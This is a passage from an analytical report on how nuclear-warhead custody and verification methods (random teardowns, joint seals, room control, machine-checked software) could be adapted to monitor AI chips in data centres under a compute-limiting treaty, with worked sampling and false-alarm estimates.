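- *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) studies radio waves inside a computer's case, which change when someone inserts a tool. Earlier work assumed that an attacker could not predict the change. The paper argues that a determined attacker might build a copy of the case and practise on it, as a state certainly could.

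Cameras are easier to obtain, but not of the quality the proposals assume. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the tamper-proof cameras the IAEA uses are not commercially available. It suggests as a substitute an ordinary security camera with built-in security hardware, but its published specifications do not confirm that the camera's images carry a time and location.

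Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other teams have built packet-cleaning equipment that works at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Nobody has yet combined the parts and let specialists attack the result. A demonstration device could consist of one server running a model, one gateway and one server to check the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

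The cluster for re-running work is further from being ready. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list even a small trusted cluster as an open problem.

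## Which custody procedures work for AI hardware

Some procedures from the warhead trials suit data centres better than others. Random selection should work better for AI monitoring devices than for warhead instruments, because a host would have to alter dozens of devices to hide much computing. Sealing and room control are harder because AI chips run constantly and technicians often repair them. None of the procedures can reveal chips that the host keeps somewhere else.

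### How AI hardware differs from a warhead

| | Warhead dismantlement | AI data centre | Effect on custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One to several hundred warheads | 100,000 or more chips at a large site | Inspectors have to sample, but one missed unit matters less |
| Use | Containers can stay closed for months | Chips run day and night | Checks interrupt valuable work |
| Repairs | Few | Dozens of hardware failures a day | The host often has an honest reason to open an enclosure |
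| Connections | Instruments can work offline | Chips need fast network links | Secrets and commands can pass through cables |
| Electronics | Designers can choose old, simple parts | AI chips have billions of transistors | Altered circuits can be too small to find cheaply |
| Samples | Inspectors may not open a warhead | Inspectors can buy chips and destroy them | Laboratories can study the real product |
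| Safety | High explosive restricts electrical equipment | Ordinary electrical and fire rules apply | Powered seals and readers are easier to accept |
| Testing | Test material can differ from weapon parts | Public AI models closely resemble secret ones | Inspectors can test a device before it handles secrets |

Open testing may be the greatest advantage AI hardware has over warheads. The AVNG's software could in principle have distinguished its oxide test sources from metal weapon parts. A monitoring device would be less able to distinguish a test from real use, because a published model performs the same kinds of calculation as a secret one. The device could still recognise a particular test, so inspectors should choose the model and data at the last moment.

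Two states could also decide for themselves how much an inspector may see, because no treaty comparable to the NPT restricts the disclosure of model weights.

### Joint design

Britain and Norway could design an information barrier together because it had one narrow task. A power sensor or network tap has a similarly narrow task. If it is separate from the AI chip, the parties can also keep an approved design when the chips change, whereas both sides had a new design to examine each time TRIS was modernised.

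Joint design will probably fail for the AI chip itself, because commercial companies design it for speed. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to persuade these companies to give up performance for security. Nvidia's AI chips, for example, have no region reserved for security functions, although several experts thought one would help. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Confidential Computing and related features on Intel and AMD products. Rival states would struggle even to check such a design, because repeating the automated steps that turn a chip's description into a physical layout can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

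### Random selection among 100,000 devices

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each with a monitoring device beside it, and an altered device hides everything its chip does. Each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, and the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The inspectors dismantle randomly chosen devices, and their laboratory detects any altered ones among them after two days' work.

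| Devices altered | Time for the hidden chips to reach 10²⁴ operations | Teardowns for a 95% chance of finding one | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 23 days | About 300 | 3 staff-years |
| 100 (0.1%) | Nearly 8 months | About 3,000 | 27 staff-years |
| 64 (0.064%) | Just under a year | About 4,600 | 42 staff-years |

The number of teardowns is calculated with the formula for sampled records, with a small correction in the last row because the sample is a noticeable share of the total. It depends mainly on the share of devices altered, so a data centre ten times as large would still need about 300 teardowns to reveal tampering with 1 per cent of its devices.

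With warhead instruments, a host needed only one altered unit in the right place, and with a batch of ten it had about a one in ten chance of getting it there. With AI hardware, the host needs dozens of altered units at once. The parties can therefore choose the smallest violation they want to catch and calculate how many units to sample.

Using one device per rack would save money but lose this advantage. With 72 chips to a rack, the data centre would need only about 1,400 devices. A single altered device would hide 72 chips, enough to reach the limit in under eleven months. The inspectors would have to dismantle 95 per cent of the devices to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

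Inspectors also have to keep selecting devices to examine after installation, because a host could replace sound devices later. A power sensor taken from a working rack could probably leave the country, since it holds little secret information. A device that has processed model weights would have to stay, for the same reason as the UK–Norway barrier's data-processing module, so inspectors would have to dismantle it in a laboratory whose exits the host controls. They could also buy AI chips of the host's type on the open market and examine those. This might reveal a flaw common to the type, but not a change the host had made to its own chips.

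The weakest assumption is that the laboratory recognises every alteration. This may be realistic for a circuit board, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with nanometre-scale features, and scanning them one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest examining a different layer in each of many copies. This works for a flaw that every copy shares, but is much less effective if only a few copies were altered. If an alteration affects one layer in 100 and the laboratory examines one layer per chip, it will recognise only one altered chip in 100. The inspectors would then need to examine about 30,000 chips instead of 300 to detect tampering that affects 1 per cent of chips.

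Some alterations may escape even a complete scan. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that laboratories could find malicious analogue circuits by examining selected parts of a chip. But in Cankaya's example, the attacker changes the treatment of the silicon without adding a circuit. The risk of missing such changes is a good reason to build monitoring devices from a few simple chips.

The host worries instead that one hidden transmitter among 100,000 devices might be enough to leak a secret. The host could scan every device, but at five minutes each that would take one person about five years. A cheaper safeguard is to put the devices on a closed network with one monitored exit and shield the building against radio signals. Baker and colleagues note that disconnecting the devices from the internet would also make it hard for the inspector to send a command to many of them at once,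 for instance to sabotage the chips.

### Joint sealing, with repairs and false alarms

The inspector's random mark and the reference photograph work as well on a device enclosure as on a warhead container. The difficulty is the number of seals. Suppose each of the 100,000 devices has one seal, which takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours. Suppose also that an untouched seal has a 1 per cent chance of appearing disturbed, and that the host has secretly opened 100 enclosures, whose seals all appear disturbed. Inspectors would then find about 1,100 seals that appear disturbed, of which only 100 would be from opened enclosures.

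| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Check every seal once | 5,000 hours, or 83 working days for ten inspectors at six hours a day |
| Check 3,000 random seals a month | 150 hours, or 25 working days for one inspector |
| False alarms in the monthly sample | About 30 |
| Genuine alarms in the monthly sample | About 3 |

Only one alarm in eleven would be genuine, and a rule based on the number of alarms would not help, because three extra alarms are well within the normal variation around thirty. Inspectors in a warhead store could not open the container behind a doubtful seal, but with AI hardware they can remove all 33 devices and dismantle them, which takes about 66 days of laboratory work. For most false alarms, the host would then have to replace a device, but there would be no diplomatic dispute.

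The sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the opened enclosures. If half of the openings leave no trace on the seal, the chance of a genuine alarm is 78 per cent after one month and 95 per cent after two. If none leaves a trace, more checks will not help.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues' failure estimate implies about 48 hardware failures a day in a data centre of this size. If a quarter of them require opening an enclosure, technicians will open one 12 times a day, or about 4,400 times a year. A host could alter 100 devices in a year by cheating in only one repair in 44. If each repair takes an hour, inspectors would have to watch closely for 12 hours a day, including some hours at night.

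Technicians could instead remove the whole sealed unit, replace it with a spare from a jointly sealed store, and open the faulty one later in a supervised workshop. Inspectors should also concentrate their teardowns on enclosures that technicians have opened. If all 100 alterations were made during that year's repairs, each to a different device, inspectors would need about 130 random teardowns from this group for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. Sampling from the whole data centre would take about 3,000 teardowns to reach the same confidence. Inspecting devices that fail is not a substitute for random sampling, because the host can avoid reporting altered ones as faulty.

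Chips removed as broken need custody too, because a host could declare working chips broken and assemble them elsewhere. If half of the repairs replaced a chip, about 2,200 chips a year would leave the hall as scrap. That many working chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about eleven days. Inspectors should therefore watch the removed chips being destroyed or keep them under joint seal.

### Control of the room

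Inspectors can control what enters and leaves a building for years. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This example comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published after a research event in April 2026. Inspectors could monitor the gates of a data centre or chip factory in the same way.

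Some parts of the method are easier to apply to AI hardware. A rack of closed servers reveals much less than an open warhead, so cameras could probably run continuously. Because states are still building data centres, inspectors could also compare a new hall with its plans before any chips arrive. But once the chips are running, the hall is never empty, so inspectors cannot search it before and after each job as they searched the dismantlement room.

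Reasoning by elimination also fails for data. Plutonium missing from one container has to be somewhere else, where a detector may find it, but a host can copy a forbidden model out of the building and nothing inside will be missing. Inspectors therefore have to control the network cables as well as the doors, and account for the chips' working time. To check for extra hardware, Scher and Thiergart suggest counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing the building's power use with what those chips should need.

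### Host operation under observation

In the 2009 and 2022 exercises, the host's staff were supposed to handle sensitive equipment while the inspectors watched. This procedure would work in a data centre for physical tasks such as fitting a seal or replacing a rack. It is much less useful when a technician installs software, because an observer can see the typing but not what the machine does with it.

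For digital tasks, inspectors need evidence they can test. They could compare the installed program's hash with the approved program's hash, or run a secret sequence of calculations before and after the host has had the device, as Vavrek and colleagues did with detector settings. Software updates could require a key from each side, like the template in CIVET.

A hash is not enough if the device calculates its own. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip, might hide its own changes. They suggest physically examining the memory that holds the firmware in a sample of devices, ideally only the small part that runs first. People watch the sample to protect it on its way to the laboratory, where the memory is examined.

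### Handling irregularities

NuDiVe's staged procedure for disputes could carry over to AI chips. Stopping all work would be far more expensive in a data centre than in warhead dismantlement, but inspectors would rarely need to do it. If each of the 33 monthly alarms switched off one chip for a week, the host would lose less than 0.01 per cent of its computing time. A fixed rule could make these shutdowns automatic.

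Restoring custody is also easier for future work. The parties can replace the doubtful device, test the chip and start again, whereas the NuDiVe inspectors needed to know the plutonium's whole history. But the parties cannot undo what happened during the gap in custody. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning.

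In the worked case, 1,000 hidden chips would finish a forbidden run in 23 days, possibly before the next monthly check. Inspectors could split the same 3,000 seal checks into four weekly rounds of 750. If the seals show every opening, each round would almost certainly find at least one of the 1,000 opened enclosures. Laboratory results would also have to arrive within days.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically. They report that states tend not to request a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid this problem, but the parties would have to consider the false-alarm rate when setting them.

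### Machine-checked software and stronger hackers

Inspectors have to establish that a device's program does what the parties agreed. One way is a machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument in which a computer verifies each step, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The AI model Claude produced them in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover compiled code, the form a processor runs, so an inspector who relied on one would not also have to trust the compiler. The need to trust the compiler was the difficulty with the Ada version of the UK–Norway barrier.

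According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply only to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

A treaty device must meet the stricter requirement of reporting the truth and sending nothing else. The altered library that Vavrek and colleagues tested counted some gamma rays twice, which it could do without crashing, so a proof that the software never crashes would not rule it out. Accidental faults can also occur without a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that software can break its own implicit rules without triggering the failures that automated tools detect.

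Someone also has to state correctly what a proof should show. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that works on software verification, give an example of an error. An AI tool had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 45. The tool specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never be met, and the translated statement became provable even though the original was false.

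In another test they cite, AI-written descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the code. A dishonest host could introduce such mismatches on purpose. Both sides should therefore agree on the specification before anyone writes a proof, just as Brotz's method starts with a complete list of requirements.

Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. Anthropic (2026) reports the progress of its programme in which Claude looks for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. If 100,000 monitoring devices run the same program, a host that finds one flaw after approval could exploit it in all of them. Dismantling a sample of the devices would not expose the attack, because every device would match the approved design.

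This raises the standard for device software and strengthens the case for keeping it small. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues compare it with open-source hypervisors, which keep the users of a shared computer apart. Some of these hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described proofs for such software as labour-intensive but expected AI to reduce the cost. The 2026 results support that expectation.

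Neither development shows whether a particular device matches its design. A proof applies to the approved program, but a device may run a different program or contain an altered chip. In an Oxford thesis, Rosemeyer (2025) came closer to the hardware by proving properties of binary code on a formally verified model of a processor. Even this result covers only the processor's design, not the chips made from it. A failed attack on one device likewise reveals little about another that the host may replace next month. Inspectors would still need random teardowns and custody.

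Inspectors may be able to avoid trusting the device for some purposes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which the provider commits to a model and then proves cryptographically that each response came from it. Inspectors could check these proofs on their own computers, without trusting the host's machine. Anthropic thinks the proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They show where the declared responses came from, but not what else the chips did, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the computing time.

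### Undeclared chips

With warheads, the initialization problem is confirming that a closed container holds a real weapon. A chip is easier to identify because inspectors can read its identifier and run it. Its maker might understate its speed to make room for hidden work, and Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones to detect this. It is harder to confirm that the host has declared all its chips, because inspectors could keep perfect custody of 100,000 declared chips and still miss another 10,000 in an unmarked warehouse.

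The IAEA had a similar problem with its earlier safeguards, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The weapons programmes involved were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close despite inspections. States then strengthened the safeguards considerably.

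One remedy is to start custody earlier, as some inspectors wanted after the 2009 exercise. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. This should work best for new chips, because few factories make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to trace. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI counted, about 202,000 would be missing, twice as many as in the worked case. At the assumed speed, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

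Another proposal is to build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive a licence, which would make hidden chips useless for forbidden work. The parties would still have to find the factories, and any older chips that lack this feature. A compulsory inventory is easier to design, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body can demand one. An inventory would also list only what the parties chose to declare, so inspectors would still need intelligence and other outside evidence.

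### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker, who is among the more optimistic about the comparison, argues that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI training through chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include secure ways to inspect chips and a limited first system that states could later extend, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

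Part of the argument is that the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is only moderate evidence, because those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If a system faced three attempts and caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, because a system with that miss rate would catch all three 5 per cent of the time. Attempts that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. These systems also mostly monitored missiles, civil nuclear material and test explosions, so their record is little evidence about instruments that must hide what they measure.

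Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In 95 per cent of the two-party cases, the states inspected each other. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution in 47 per cent of cases, and these inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. The researchers therefore recommend a new international organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and keep on-site inspections in reserve. The data cover which mechanisms states agreed to, but not how well they worked. Greater reliance on remote monitoring would make custody of the devices more important.

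They acknowledge three weaknesses in the comparison:

- The same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- International inspectors earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million.
- AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision.

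The pay gap matters less for custody, because checking seals and watching repairs require care and training but not expertise in building AI models. The laboratory and the cluster that re-runs declared work would need the scarce specialists.

Daley calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers useful ways to think about access, spying and uncertainty, but some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. A state that expects a lasting advantage from winning an AI race may have no similar reason to show restraint.

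Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Data that show compliance can also reveal other things, so the host restricts the data. The inspector is then less certain and asks for more access, which worries the host further. Inspectors who watch 12 repairs a day, for example, will learn how reliable the host's computers are. Daley wants hosts to be able to verify what a monitoring system collects, keeps and discloses.

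Technical evidence cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable either. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements. Choosing between 300 and 3,000 teardowns would also be a political judgement, although the parties could at least calculate what they would probably detect with each number.

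Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately and finds some that could transfer to AI. A shared database of public information is among the easiest, since researchers could build one without any government's permission. Krawec reports that people often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because of differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states, but takes no side on whether to create one.

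Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while there is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. They add that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it changes faster than states can negotiate. They still use the nuclear comparison, partly because nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rival superpowers developing ways to verify agreements.

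Their objection is convincing for rules about what a model can do, such as a ban on models that help design weapons. It is much weaker for limits on computing, because inspectors can count chips, measure power and examine seals. But limits on computing restrict danger only indirectly. As Daley notes, more efficient methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and some models gain abilities from extra computing after training.

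Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to treaty positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system, but AI would need much shorter test cycles. A trial with a few hundred monitoring devices could measure how long a seal check takes, how often an untouched seal raises an alarm, and how many planted alterations a laboratory misses. Negotiators could then replace the assumptions in the 100,000-device case with these measurements.
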